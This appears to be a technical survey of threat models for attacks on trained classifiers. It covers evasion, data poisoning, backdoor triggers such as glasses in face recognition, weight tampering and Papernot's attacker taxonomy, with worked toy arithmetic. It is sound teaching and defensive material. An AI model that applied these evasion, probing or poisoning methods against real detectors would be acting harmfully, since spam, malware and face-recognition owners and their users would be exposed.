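# Threat models for evading or impersonating a trained classifier

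## The parts of a trained classifier and of a threat model

A classifier, such as a spam filter, malware detector or face-recognition system, is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. To train it, a learning algorithm goes through examples whose classes people already know and adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers mostly agree with theirs. Once the classifier is in use, an outsider who wants a wrong answer from it usually cannot change those numbers but can still change the input. An evasion attack changes an input so that an already trained classifier errs on it. The attacker may accept any wrong answer (dodging) or want a particular one, such as a colleague's name at a face-recognition gate (impersonation).

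Such attacks predate the current generation of neural networks. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, soon followed by Lowd and Meek, got spam past simple filters by changing a few carefully chosen words while keeping the message readable. Interest grew sharply about ten years later, after Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes almost invisible to a person could make image-recognition networks misclassify images.

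An attacker's success depends heavily on which parts of the classifier the attacker knows about, and how well. An attacker can know one part perfectly and another not at all.

### From object to label

A malware detector classifies a program file using a list of numbers, called features, that software measures from the file, such as how often certain instructions occur. The feature space is the set of all such lists, together with the map that turns real files into them. An attacker who is wrong about the map can waste a lot of effort. Biggio and Roli give the example of a detector that watches what a program does when it runs. Adding code that never executes changes the file but none of the features, so the verdict stays the same.

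Image classifiers also have this map, though it is easier to overlook because the features are the pixels. *SoK*, a survey of machine-learning security by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), follows a traffic sign from the camera through digital processing to the model, and from the model's output ("stop sign") to the car's braking. An attacker can interfere at the start of this pipeline by altering the sign, or at the model's input by altering pixel values. A change to the sign has to survive everything between the camera and the model, so *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) counts the preprocessing as part of the system under attack.

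The model's architecture and parameters determine how it computes one or more scores from the features. The architecture is the form of the computation: how many layers a neural network has, how they connect, and which activation function each unit applies. The parameters are the values set during training, chiefly weights, which multiply the incoming numbers, and biases, which shift the result. Two companies can use the same published architecture and have entirely different parameters because they trained on different data. Older papers may define these terms differently. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) includes the weights and biases in "network architecture", and a reader who misses this will greatly underestimate what the paper's attacker knows.

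The classifier then converts the scores into a label. With two classes, a threshold is enough. A malware detector, for example, reports malware if the score is above the threshold and otherwise lets the file through. With many classes, a neural network usually produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function rescales the logits to numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities, and the class with the largest number becomes the label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out this sequence in full. The sequence matters for a threat model because the classifier's owner can reveal the output of any stage. Some services return all the probabilities, others return only the label, and some systems show outsiders only the consequence, such as whether a gate opens.

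Two more parts, the learning algorithm and the training data, are used only during training. The algorithm sets the parameters using the examples in the data. The parameters then stay fixed, so the detector would still work if its owner deleted the data. An attacker may still use the training data, or similar data, to train a surrogate model, which is a stand-in for the target.

Biggio and Roli represent most of this as a tuple, (D, X, f, w), for the training data, feature set, learning algorithm and trained parameters. A hat over a letter means the attacker has only an estimate of that component. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which re-examines published defences, gives a slightly longer list of what a defender might reveal or withhold. It adds any randomness the classifier uses when it runs, whether an attacker without the weights may submit queries, and what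 kind of output those queries return. Biggio and Roli also doubt that any attacker knows nothing about the target. Someone attacking an animal-recognition network, for example, knows at least that it was trained on pictures of animals.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives a good argument for requiring one even when no real attacker is in view. A scientific claim must be one that an experiment could contradict, and "this classifier is robust" doesn't meet that standard unless it specifies which attackers it covers. Otherwise, anyone defending the claim can dismiss a successful attack as outside its intended meaning. A claim that covered every conceivable attacker would be trivially false, since somebody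 with access to the machine could flip bits in the stored weights.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models or objectives. For example, if an attacker who had the weights succeeded 90 per cent of the time against one classifier, and an attacker who saw only labels succeeded 40 per cent of the time against another, the two rates would not show which classifier was weaker.

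The threat model in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) is short but complete, and can be summarized by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The goal is to change a malicious input that the classifier labels correctly into one that it labels benign. The attacker can submit any syntactically valid input and see the resulting label, but knows only what these labels reveal. All manipulation happens after training.

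The literature often mixes knowledge and capability. Papernot and colleagues' 2015 taxonomy lists its levels of knowledge under "adversarial capabilities". The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, has a separate heading for knowledge but counts query access as a capability. The clearest way to separate the two is to define knowledge as what the attacker can read (the weights, the training files, the returned labels) and capability as what the attacker can change. NIST notes that even an attacker who cannot alter the model or its data may mount a stronger attack by having access to them. For example, reading the training set can help an attacker plan evasion, while altering it is a different attack, called poisoning. A query involves both capability and knowledge, since the attacker controls the input and learns from the answer, so a careful threat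 model states the permitted inputs and the visible outputs separately.

Computing power doesn't fit well under either knowledge or constraints on the input, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists it separately. That seems sensible, as long as nobody mistakes a modest increase in the computation an attack needs for safety. *Obfuscated Gradients* argues that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second, if the attack otherwise does equally well against both.

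Serban and colleagues point out that a threat model describes a hypothetical attacker, who may have little in common with any real one. Judging whether the description is realistic requires knowledge of the application.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An evasion attack produces an adversarial example, which broadly means any input designed to make a machine-learning system err. Most research uses a narrower definition, which Carlini and colleagues state formally. For a natural input x, a distance measure D and a small number ε, called the budget, a changed input x′ is a valid adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the classifier gets x′ wrong. The difference x′ − x is called the perturbation. The budget is meant to keep the true class fixed. Without it, an attacker could repaint a picture of a cat until it showed a dog, and the classifier would be correct to answer "dog".

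Three distances dominate, and they disagree about what "small" means:

- **L0** counts the features that changed, however far each one moved.
- **L2** is ordinary straight-line distance: square each change, add the squares, take the root.
- **L∞** ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single feature. The number of features that change does not affect it.

In an extreme example, Carlini and Wagner made a large image-recognition network misclassify pictures by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, the smallest step the file format allows. The change is invisible to people and about as small as possible when measured by L∞, but it can be enormous when measured by L0 because it may alter nearly every pixel. They add that no distance matches human perception perfectly, and they decline to say which is best.

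Some attackers don't need to keep their changes small. Modified malware must still work as malware, but it can usually grow by a megabyte without anyone minding. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this and call Lp budgets (the family to which all three distances belong) highly limited as a description of real threats. They defend these budgets on the grounds that a precise budget allows precise work, and that a classifier that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. But a classifier's success against small changes is little evidence that it will withstand large changes that leave the attacker's purpose intact.

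An accurate classifier can still have such errors nearby, partly because accuracy is an average. Papernot and colleagues, in the 2016 survey, observe that training aims for low expected error on the inputs that normally occur. Inputs that almost never occur contribute almost nothing to that average, so a classifier can misclassify a great many of them and still score close to 100 per cent on a test. An attacker can search for those errors instead of drawing inputs at random.

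### A classifier small enough to work by hand

A toy example makes the arithmetic visible. Let a detector measure two features, x1 and x2, and compute the score

g(x) = 2·x1 + x2 − 4.

The detector's architecture is a weighted sum with a threshold, and its parameters are the weights 2 and 1 and the bias −4. It flags an input when the score is above zero and accepts it otherwise. The attacker holds a malicious input with feature values (3, 1). Its score is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 − 4 = 3, so the detector flags it.

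An attacker who knows all this can work out the smallest change that gets past the classifier. The score has to fall by 3. Decreasing x1 alone lowers it by 2 per unit of distance, and decreasing x2 alone lowers it by 1. Decreasing both features in proportion to their weights lowers it by √(2² + 1²) = √5, or about 2.24, per unit of L2 distance. No other direction lowers the score faster, so the smallest change has length 3/√5, or about 1.34.

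*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) presents a method for finding small perturbations. For any linear score, the method divides the score by the sum of the squared weights, multiplies by the weights, and subtracts the result from the input. Here it subtracts 3/5 times (2, 1), which is (1.2, 0.6), and the input moves from (3, 1) to (1.8, 0.4). The new score is 3.6 + 0.4 − 4 = 0, and the detector accepts the input.

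"Nearest" here means nearest in L2. Other distances pick other points, all of them with a score of exactly zero:

| Changed input | Features changed (L0) | L2 distance | L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.8, 0.4) | 2 | 1.34 | 1.2 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| (1.5, 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A cautious attacker would push the score well below zero. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues note that a defender can thwart an input that only just crosses the boundary by adjusting the threshold slightly. If the toy detector began to flag everything above −0.1, the point (1.8, 0.4) would be caught. Their attacker therefore fixes a maximum distance and pushes the score as low as possible within it. With a maximum distance of 2 in the toy example, the same direction leads to about (1.21, 0.11), where the score is −1.47.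 Biggio and Roli think the main misconception about evasion is that adversarial examples must be minimal. Minimal changes measure how sensitive a classifier is, but an attacker who can make larger changes will do so.

The toy example also shows why a threat model should specify the attacker's capability separately from their knowledge. Biggio and colleagues note that an attacker can add content to a PDF malware file but cannot feasibly remove any. Suppose the same holds here, so that x1 and x2 can only rise. Because both weights are positive, no permitted change can lower the score, and an attacker who knows every number in the detector still cannot evade it.

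With free movement in both directions, the attack took one line of arithmetic, using the two features, the linear form of the score, and the values 2, 1 and −4. It needed no training data or queries. Few outsiders start with this much information, so the rest of this report considers how much of the attack still works when the defender hides parts of the classifier.

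## Attacking after training versus poisoning the training

In the toy example, the attacker changed the file and left the detector alone. An attacker who could influence the detector's training could instead poison it, altering the training data or the training process so that the resulting classifier is faulty. Poisoning can get the same malicious file accepted without changing it, but evasion and poisoning are different mathematical problems, and a defence against one may do nothing against the other.

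### Two optimization problems

Biggio and Roli write evasion as a search over a single input. The attacker starts with an input x of true class k and looks for a changed input x′ that solves

maximize (highest wrong-class score at x′) − (score of class k at x′), subject to D(x, x′) ≤ d_max,

where d_max is the budget. If the difference is positive, some wrong class has beaten the right one. An attacker who wants one particular class maximizes that class's score minus the highest of the others. Further constraints can keep pixel values between 0 and 255, or freeze the background of a photograph so that only the object in it changes. The scores depend on the trained parameters w, which stay fixed throughout the search. The attacker can also treat each input separately, because changing one has no effect on the scores of another.

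Poisoning is a search over training data, and the parameters are part of the result. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, express it as a bilevel optimization problem, meaning one problem nested inside another. Let T be the clean training data, P the examples the attacker adds, and V a separate set of clean examples for measuring the damage. Then

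- outer problem: choose P to maximize L(V, ŵ);
- inner problem: ŵ is the w that minimizes the training objective on T and P together.

L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answers get worse. The attacker chooses P, which affects the outer objective only through ŵ, the parameters that the owner's training produces. An attacker who wants particular errors relabels V with the desired wrong answers and minimizes the loss instead.

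The nesting means that poisoning takes much more computation. An evader with a copy of the classifier can test a candidate x′ by running the classifier once, while a poisoner has to train a classifier on each candidate P to test it. Gradient-based methods also have to calculate how a small change in a poison example changes the final parameters, which means differentiating through the whole of training. Earlier attacks replaced the training run with the equations that hold at its optimum, but this worked only for a limited range of learners, such as support vector machines and logistic regression. Muñoz-González and colleagues instead traced the sequence of parameter updates backwards, reconstructing each earlier state because storing them all would take too much memory. This let them attack neural networks directly. They also found that poison computed against one learning algorithm can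 harm another, so the attacker doesn't necessarily need the owner's exact algorithm.

### Exploratory and causative attacks

The distinction goes back to *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), which uses a network intrusion detector as its running example. In the paper's terminology, a causative attack alters training by influencing the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and uses other techniques, such as probing, to discover information about the trained classifier.

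*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) models both kinds of attack as games in which the defender moves first by choosing a learning algorithm. In the exploratory game, the attacker then chooses a procedure for generating the inputs that the trained classifier will receive. In the causative game, the attacker also chooses a second procedure, which shapes the training data. A causative attacker can therefore do everything an exploratory attacker can, and may combine poisoning and evasion in one campaign.

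Biggio and Roli, like Muñoz-González and colleagues, treat "causative" and "exploratory" as other names for poisoning and evasion. That is close enough for most purposes, but evasion covers only the exploratory attacks that make the classifier err. In one of the 2010 examples of an exploratory attack, a spammer forges the victim's address as the sender, so that bounce messages and angry replies flood the victim's inbox. This attack can work without the filter misclassifying any of those messages.

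A causative example from the same paper shows that poisoning doesn't require false labels. A spammer plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" to people whose filter ignores word order. The spammer first sends the innocuous "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", which contains the same words. The filter's owner retrains it with this message among the legitimate ones, and the sales pitch later has a better chance of getting through.

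### Both attacks on the toy detector

The toy detector scores a file as g(x) = 2·x1 + x2 − 4 and flags anything above zero. To poison it, the attacker needs to know something about how the owner trains it. Suppose the weights are fixed at 2 and 1, and training sets only the constant, using the crude rule that no file the owner has labelled benign may be flagged. The training program computes 2·x1 + x2 for every file labelled benign and sets the constant to minus the largest value. In the clean data that value is 4, so the constant is −4.

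The attacker now contributes one harmless program with features (3, 1). An analyst inspects it and correctly labels it benign. The largest value rises to 7, and training sets the constant to −7. The attacker's malicious file, which also has features (3, 1), scores 7 − 7 = 0 and gets through unchanged.

| File | Original detector | After evasion | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's malware, (3, 1) | 3, flagged | moved to (1.8, 0.4): 0, accepted | 0, accepted |
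| Someone else's malware, (2, 1) | 1, flagged | 1, flagged | −2, accepted |
| A third malicious file, (4, 1) | 5, flagged | 5, flagged | 2, flagged |

Evasion doesn't change the detector's results for other people's files, but poisoning lets in every file for which 2·x1 + x2 is above 4 and no more than 7, including malware from people unconnected to the attacker. Poisoning also works for the attacker who can only increase the two features and so can't evade the original detector, because the malicious file gets through unchanged once the constant is −7.

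A single example was enough only because the training rule was brittle. If the rule had ignored the highest-scoring tenth of the benign files, the attacker would have needed to supply more than a tenth of all the benign files.

### Differences in practice

An evader must be able to submit an input to the finished classifier, while a poisoner needs a route into the training data and has to use it before the owner trains. Barreno and colleagues consider this timing the main limitation for the spammer with the watches, because the attack fails if the filter has not retrained on the harmless messages before the campaign begins. Routes into training data are common, though. Many spam filters train on all the mail they receive, and malware researchers collect samples from deliberately exposed machines, where anyone can leave a file.

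The poisoner often can't control the training labels, but the harmless look-alike isn't the only way around this. Barreno and colleagues describe an attack by Newsome and others on Polygraph, a system that generates signatures for computer worms. The attacker adds the same irrelevant features to all the malicious samples that the system trains on, and these samples are still correctly labeled as malicious. Polygraph then treats those features as a necessary part of the worm, so the attacker can evade detection by releasing a version without them.

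An evasion attack affects only the inputs the attacker has changed. A poisoned classifier keeps making its errors for as long as it is in use, and retraining doesn't help if the poisoned data is still in the training set. Poisoning can also harm users who have sent nothing unusual, because the attacker can aim to have legitimate inputs rejected, for instance by making a filter block a competitor's messages.

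Poisoning and evasion leave evidence in different places. Barreno and colleagues suggested in 2006 that the owner of an intrusion detector keep a special test set of known intrusions, variants of them and random points similar to them, and run it after training. An unusually high number of misses could indicate poisoning. To detect probing by a would-be evader, they suggested watching for a sudden cluster of inputs near the decision boundary. They proposed defending against evasion by hiding information from the attacker, and against poisoning by limiting how much the training data can influence the classifier, for example by penalizing complex solutions. Such a penalty also reduces the influence of legitimate data. They described all these ideas as speculative, and the special test set can reveal only the kinds of error that its designers thought to include.

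### How much corrupted data a learner can withstand

An owner who accepts data from outsiders would like to know how much of it can be bad. A theorem by Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, gives a limit that applies to every learning algorithm. As Papernot and colleagues report it, a learner can achieve error ε only if the corrupted share β of the training data satisfies

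β ≤ ε/(1 + ε).

For an error of 10 per cent (ε = 0.1), the limit is 0.1/1.1 = 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The original theorem is slightly stricter, because the learner fails even when β is exactly 1/11.

The proof constructs two situations that produce identical training data but have different rules for what counts as malicious. Under rule 1, files of type u are malicious and files of type w are benign. Under rule 2, w is malicious and u is benign. Type v is malicious under both. If rule 1 is true, a tenth of the genuine malicious examples are u and the rest are v, and the attacker uses every corrupted example to present w as malicious. If rule 2 is true, a tenth are w and the rest are v, and the attacker presents u as malicious.

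When the attacker corrupts one eleventh of the examples, the learner sees the same mixture under either rule: one eleventh u, one eleventh w and nine elevenths v. Under rule 1, the share of u is 10/11 × 1/10 = 1/11, which matches the attacker's share of w. The attacker does the equivalent among the benign examples. More data or computing power won't help, because nothing in the data distinguishes the rules. A classifier that is right under one rule has an error of 10 per cent under the other.

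This is a worst case, so 9 per cent of bad data will not ruin every classifier. Papernot and colleagues report an experiment on support vector machines in which an attacker who flipped labels at random had to flip about 40 per cent of them to degrade the classifier. An attacker who started with the examples the classifier was most confident about had to flip only 30 per cent. A share below 9 per cent does not guarantee that the learner will succeed, either. Kearns and Li show that a learner with enough data and unlimited time can succeed by fitting the sample as closely as possible, provided the corrupted share is below ε/4, which is 2.5 per cent here.

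The theorem also assumes that chance determines which examples the attacker may replace. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares this "malicious" attacker with a "nasty" one, who reads the whole data set before choosing which examples to corrupt. If η is the corrupted share and the classifier doesn't randomize its answers, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is η/(1 − η) against the malicious attacker, which is the Kearns–Li bound rearranged, and 2η against the nasty one. With one eleventh of the data corrupted, that is 10 per cent against the malicious attacker and about 18 per cent against the nasty one. To keep error to 10 per cent against the nasty attacker, the owner can tolerate only 5 per cent corruption. A threat model for poisoning should therefore specify who picks the corrupted examples as well as how many there are.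 An insider who can edit any record in the database is much closer to the nasty attacker than an outsider whose submissions happen to make up some share of the data.

Those figures ignore computing time, whereas Blanc and colleagues' own results concern efficient algorithms, meaning ones that run in a reasonable amount of time. If the algorithm has to work for every distribution of inputs, the two attackers are essentially equivalent, because an efficient algorithm that survives one at a given rate can be converted into one that survives the other at the same rate, with some additional error. If the distribution is fixed in advance, the gap between the attackers can be arbitrarily large. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, there are tasks that efficient algorithms can learn despite malicious corruption at some rate, while nasty corruption at a thousandth of that rate keeps them below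 51 per cent accuracy. Blanc and colleagues built these tasks for the proof, so they are little guide to what happens to an image classifier. But nobody seems to have asked the basic question of how the two attackers compare before, which suggests that the theory of poisoning is still quite immature.

### Backdoors

When an attack has one step in training and another at test time, it helps to ask whether the attacker has changed the classifier's answer for an input they never touched. Poisoning can do this by changing the data or procedure that determines the classifier's behaviour, but evasion can't.

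A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger. Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, planted one in face-recognition models by adding images to the training set. In their illustration, the trigger is a particular pair of ordinary reading glasses. The model recognizes different people wearing that pair as one person the attacker chose, while a different pair doesn't have this effect. Adding about 50 images to a training set of around 600,000 gave a success rate above 90 per cent. When the trigger was a single chosen image instead of a pattern, 5 added images were enough. The attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data, so the attack is a counterexample to Papernot and colleagues' earlier observation that training-time attacks require some knowledge of the learner.

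Fifty images in 600,000 is less than 0.01 per cent, roughly a thousandth of the Kearns–Li limit. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about average error on normal inputs, because a backdoored model still performs well on those. An ordinary accuracy test is likely to miss the backdoor for the same reason.

This is poisoning, even though the attacker has to wear glasses at test time, because the glasses work only if the added images are in the training set, and then they work for anyone. The attacker also wears glasses in an evasion attack by Sharif and colleagues, who exclude poisoning from their threat model, but the pattern on those glasses is computed to fool a network that nobody has tampered with.

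An attacker can also publish a pre-trained network that contains a backdoor and wait for others to build on it. Biggio and Roli count this as poisoning. The term fits most clearly when the victim trains the network further, because the attacker has then corrupted the starting point of that training.

### Classifiers that keep changing

An online learner continues to update its parameters while in use, so it may both classify an attacker's input and train on it. A spammer who rewords a message to get past a filter is evading it, and if the filter then trains on that message and becomes more lenient towards later ones, the spammer has also poisoned it. Muñoz-González and colleagues give the example of PDFRate, an online malware detector that let users confirm or dispute its verdicts, so a malicious user could gradually degrade it with false feedback. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that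 such gradual attacks may be hard to detect. The whole taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, is about online learners.

Papernot and colleagues describe an attack by Kloft and others on an anomaly detector that flags anything too far from the average of recent data. The attacker inserts points that pull the average in the direction they want, and the detector's boundary moves with it.

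A face template that updates itself would be open to the same attack. Suppose a phone represents faces as points and accepts any photo within distance 1 of its owner's stored template. After each acceptance, it moves the template a tenth of the way towards the new photo. An attacker whose face is at distance 3 from the template presents a series of doctored photos, each at distance 1 from the current template in the direction of the attacker's own face. Each photo moves the template by 0.1, so after 20 photos it has moved by 2, and the phone accepts the attacker's unaltered face. If the owner's face was at the original template, the phone now rejects the owner. Regular use by the owner in the meantime would pull the template back. Each doctored photo is evasion, since the phone wrongly accepts it, but the series is poisoning, because it changes the result for two unaltered faces.

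Models that adapt at test time adjust some of their parameters to the inputs they are processing. If the model adapts to one input and then resets, the attacker can affect only that input's result. This is evasion, and the adaptation step is part of the classifier the attacker has to fool. If the model adapts to a whole batch, or keeps its changes for later inputs, the attack is poisoning because one person's input can alter another person's result, even if the effect disappears with the next batch.

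### Decoy photos in a lookup database

A face-search service can be open to poisoning even if it never retrains its network. The network turns each photo into a list of numbers, and the service compares a new photo with a database of labelled ones and returns the closest matches. In *FoggySight*, Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno (2020) propose that volunteers protect other people's privacy by adding decoys to this database. A volunteer slightly alters a photo so that its numbers are close to those of the protected person's photos, then uploads it to social media under the volunteer's own name for the service to collect. When someone later searches with a street photo of the protected person, the decoys crowd out the genuine matches.

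With access to the network, the volunteers needed two to four decoys for every clean photo of the protected person. Without it, they needed more decoys and larger alterations, but with the right settings they could reduce the identification rate on Microsoft's Azure Face service to below 10 per cent.

Evtimov and colleagues are right to call this scheme poisoning, although it resembles evasion in that each decoy is an adversarial example against a fixed network. The volunteers and the protected person don't control the search photo, but the decoys still change the search result. The relevant classifier is the network together with its database, and the database plays the same role as training data in other classifiers.

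### Tampering with stored weights

Someone with access to the machine could change the weights after training. Biggio and Roli group manipulation of a trained model with poisoning. Chen and colleagues treat it as a separate way to create a backdoor that requires a much stronger attacker, because it involves direct access to the system. It is not evasion, since the input stays the same, and Papernot and colleagues' definition of an inference-time attack excludes any change to the parameters.

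Poisoning here means corrupting the training, so tampering with the finished weights belongs in a third category. Its effects, like those of poisoning, last and can reach every user, but the defences are different. Cleaning the training data wouldn't remove the change unless the owner also retrained. Comparing the stored file with a trusted copy made at the end of training would expose tampering but not poisoning, because the copy would be poisoned too.

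## Papernot's taxonomy of goals and capabilities

In 2015 Papernot and colleagues proposed a grid for classifying attacks on trained neural networks. One axis lists four attacker goals, and the other lists five kinds of attacker, who differ in what they know about the network. The grid covers only attacks made after training, so it excludes poisoning and tampering with the weights. It also covers only attacks on the integrity of the output, meaning whether the network gives the right answer. Later surveys borrowed heavily from this grid and from a broader scheme that Papernot published with other colleagues in 2016, but they often changed what the terms mean.

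### Four goals

The goals run roughly from the easiest to the hardest:

- **Confidence reduction:** the attacker makes the network less sure of its answer.
- **Misclassification:** the attacker changes the answer to any class other than the original one.
- **Targeted misclassification:** the attacker produces an input that the network puts in a class of the attacker's choice.
- **Source/target misclassification:** the attacker takes a particular input and gets the network to put it in a particular class.

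Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues illustrate these goals with road signs in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018). The network may classify a stop sign correctly but with less confidence, classify a stop sign as some other sign, classify any image as a "go" sign, or classify a stop sign specifically as a "go" sign.

Confidence reduction can be enough to evade a detector. Papernot and colleagues point out in their 2016 survey that an intrusion detector may raise an alarm only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 90 per cent, an attacker who lowers the detector's confidence from 95 to 85 per cent avoids the alarm, even though "attack" is still the most likely class.

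The two targeted goals differ in where the attacker starts. Nguyen and colleagues generated images that look like noise to a person but that a network confidently labels as, for example, a television. Such an image has no correct class, so Papernot and colleagues count this as targeted misclassification. Szegedy and colleagues started from a photograph of a vehicle and altered it imperceptibly until the network labeled it an ostrich, which is source/target misclassification. The 2016 survey plays down the security risk of noise images because no person would assign them to a class. That argument applies only when a person sees the input, and an unattended face-recognition gate might accept a noise image.

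Misclassification is the same as dodging, and both targeted goals are forms of impersonation. An attacker who achieves source/target misclassification has also achieved misclassification and targeted misclassification, but neither of those two implies the other. Dodging doesn't involve choosing the new class, and an attacker can create noise that the classifier labels a television without changing the class of any existing input.

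### Five attackers

Papernot and colleagues name each attacker after what the attacker has:

- **Training data and network architecture.** This attacker knows the training data, the training algorithm and the complete trained network. An engineer on the team that built the network would qualify.
- **Network architecture.** This attacker knows the layers, activation functions, weights and biases, but doesn't need the training data. An example is someone who extracts the network from a phone app. The 2016 survey notes that companies compress models and install them on smartphones, where reverse engineering may recover the parameters.
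- **Training data.** This attacker has a surrogate dataset, drawn from the same distribution as the owner's, and doesn't know the architecture. Someone might collect PDF malware from the same public sources as a detector's owner, train some commonly used networks on it, and look for inputs that fool them.
- **Oracle.** This attacker can submit inputs and see the resulting outputs, like a customer of an online image-labelling service.
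- **Samples.** This attacker has a collection of inputs and the network's outputs for them but can't choose the inputs. A leaked log of scanned files and verdicts would provide this.

Two of the capability names are misleading. The "training data" attacker has data similar to the owner's but may never have seen the owner's data. "Network architecture" includes the weights, so it is easy to misread the paper's introduction, which describes crafting adversarial examples "solely by using knowledge of the DNN architecture", as though a published diagram of the layers would be enough. A later footnote explains that the method uses the trained parameters. The paper's own attack works at the "network architecture" level and could make the classifier assign handwritten digits to a chosen class 97 per cent of the time.

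The definition groups the weights with the layers, so the grid has no level for an attacker who knows the layers but not the weights. This is a serious gap because anyone can look up a published architecture, while the weights are usually much harder to get.

The paper is also slightly inconsistent about the levels. Its review of earlier work places several attacks under "Architecture and Training Tools", which isn't the name of any of the five attackers. These attacks calculate how the training loss changes with the input, so they need a loss function. But an attacker who has the weights can choose a suitable loss function, so knowing the owner's training tools adds little.

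### The analogy with code-breaking

Papernot and colleagues compare the oracle attacker to a chosen-plaintext attacker in cryptography, who picks messages and sees how a cipher encrypts them under an unknown key. They compare the samples attacker to a known-plaintext attacker, who has some messages and their encryptions but did not choose the messages. A classifier's input corresponds to the message, its output to the encrypted text and its hidden parameters to the key.

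The toy detector from the first section shows why choosing inputs matters. It scores a file as 2·x1 + x2 − 4 and flags anything above zero. Suppose an oracle attacker knows that the detector uses a weighted sum of these two features but doesn't know the weights. The attacker holds x2 at 1 and varies x1, halving the interval each time, and after about ten queries finds that the verdict changes at x1 = 1.5. Another ten or so queries with x2 at 0 show a change at x1 = 2. Because the boundary is a straight line, the points (1.5, 1) and (2, 0) determine it, and the attacker can now predict the verdict for any file without having seen the weights.

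A samples attacker might have a log showing only that the detector accepted (1, 1) and flagged (3, 2). This is consistent with a detector that flags files with x1 above 2, and also with one that flags files with x2 above 1.5. The first would flag the attacker's own file at (3, 1) and the second would accept it, but the attacker can't submit anything to find out which rule the detector uses. More entries would narrow the possibilities only if some happened to lie near the boundary. Papernot and colleagues expect samples to be useful only in very large quantities, though they didn't test this intuition.

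They extend the analogy to differential cryptanalysis, in which a code-breaker encrypts pairs of slightly different messages and studies how the results differ. This comparison understates the danger to classifiers. Cipher designers try to make a tiny change in the message scramble the whole output, so that the differences reveal as little as possible. A classifier, however, should usually give similar answers to similar inputs, so an attacker who can see the scores can make a small change, check whether it helped and continue. The attacker also doesn't need to recover the "key", because one wrong answer may be enough.

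### Why the order is only partial

Papernot and colleagues "loosely organized" the five attackers from strongest to weakest. Under a stricter test, one attacker is at least as strong as another if the first can reproduce everything the second knows or could find out. The attacker with both the data and the network passes this test against all the others. An attacker with the weights can run the network privately on any input, and so can do anything an oracle attacker can, without a limit on queries. The training-data attacker is harder to rank this way.

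Suppose two companies train the toy detector on the same data, but one then decides to flag every file that scores above −1 instead of above 0. The training-data attacker has the same information about both companies and can't tell which detector is which. An oracle attacker can tell with one query, because a file at (1.8, 0.4) scores 0 and only the company with the lower threshold flags it. So the training-data attacker can't learn everything the oracle attacker can.

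An oracle attacker also can't always learn what a training-data attacker knows. Under the crude training rule used earlier to illustrate poisoning, the detector's constant depends only on the highest-scoring benign file, so two companies with very different files could end up with identical detectors. An oracle attacker would get the same answers from both and could never work out what either company's ordinary files look like, whereas the training-data attacker has a collection of such files. Neither attacker is stronger in general, so the levels form a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking.

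| Attacker | At least as strong as | No general ranking against |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and architecture | All the others | None |
| Architecture, including weights | Oracle; samples, given the same inputs | Training data |
| Training data | None | Architecture, oracle, samples |
| Oracle | Samples, given the same inputs and enough queries | Training data |
| Samples | None | Training data |

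Whether the training-data attacker or the oracle attacker is stronger in practice depends on how good the first one's stand-in is and how many queries the second can make, neither of which the category names specify. An oracle attacker limited to one query learns almost nothing, while a training-data attacker with a good stand-in may succeed at the first attempt. If queries are unlimited and the surrogate dataset is poor, the oracle attacker is likely to have the advantage. Papernot and colleagues suggest specifying how many queries the oracle attacker may make, or how quickly. They also say that attacks using a stand-in depend on the size and quality of the surrogate dataset and on the network trained on it.

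The attacker who has only samples may belong higher than last in the ranking. A large log contains inputs that people submitted and the target's outputs for them, including its mistakes. Such a log could easily be better for training a stand-in than a surrogate dataset with correct labels.

Ranking the architecture attacker above the training-data attacker makes much more sense, because the weights are usually far more useful for finding errors. But the training data can still help. Papernot and colleagues found that the adversarial digits in their experiments always had larger differences between neighbouring pixels than ordinary digits did. They warn that filtering on this difference may not work in other settings, but an owner could try it. An attacker with the weights but no ordinary images wouldn't know how much variation such a filter was likely to tolerate.

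### What the grid leaves out

The grid assumes that the attacker knows what the features are, which is reasonable for images of digits but not for malware. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, found that one well-known "black-box" attack assumed complete knowledge of the features, while another assumed access only to the raw data from which the features come. They add that security companies often protect their detectors by hiding features rather than algorithms.

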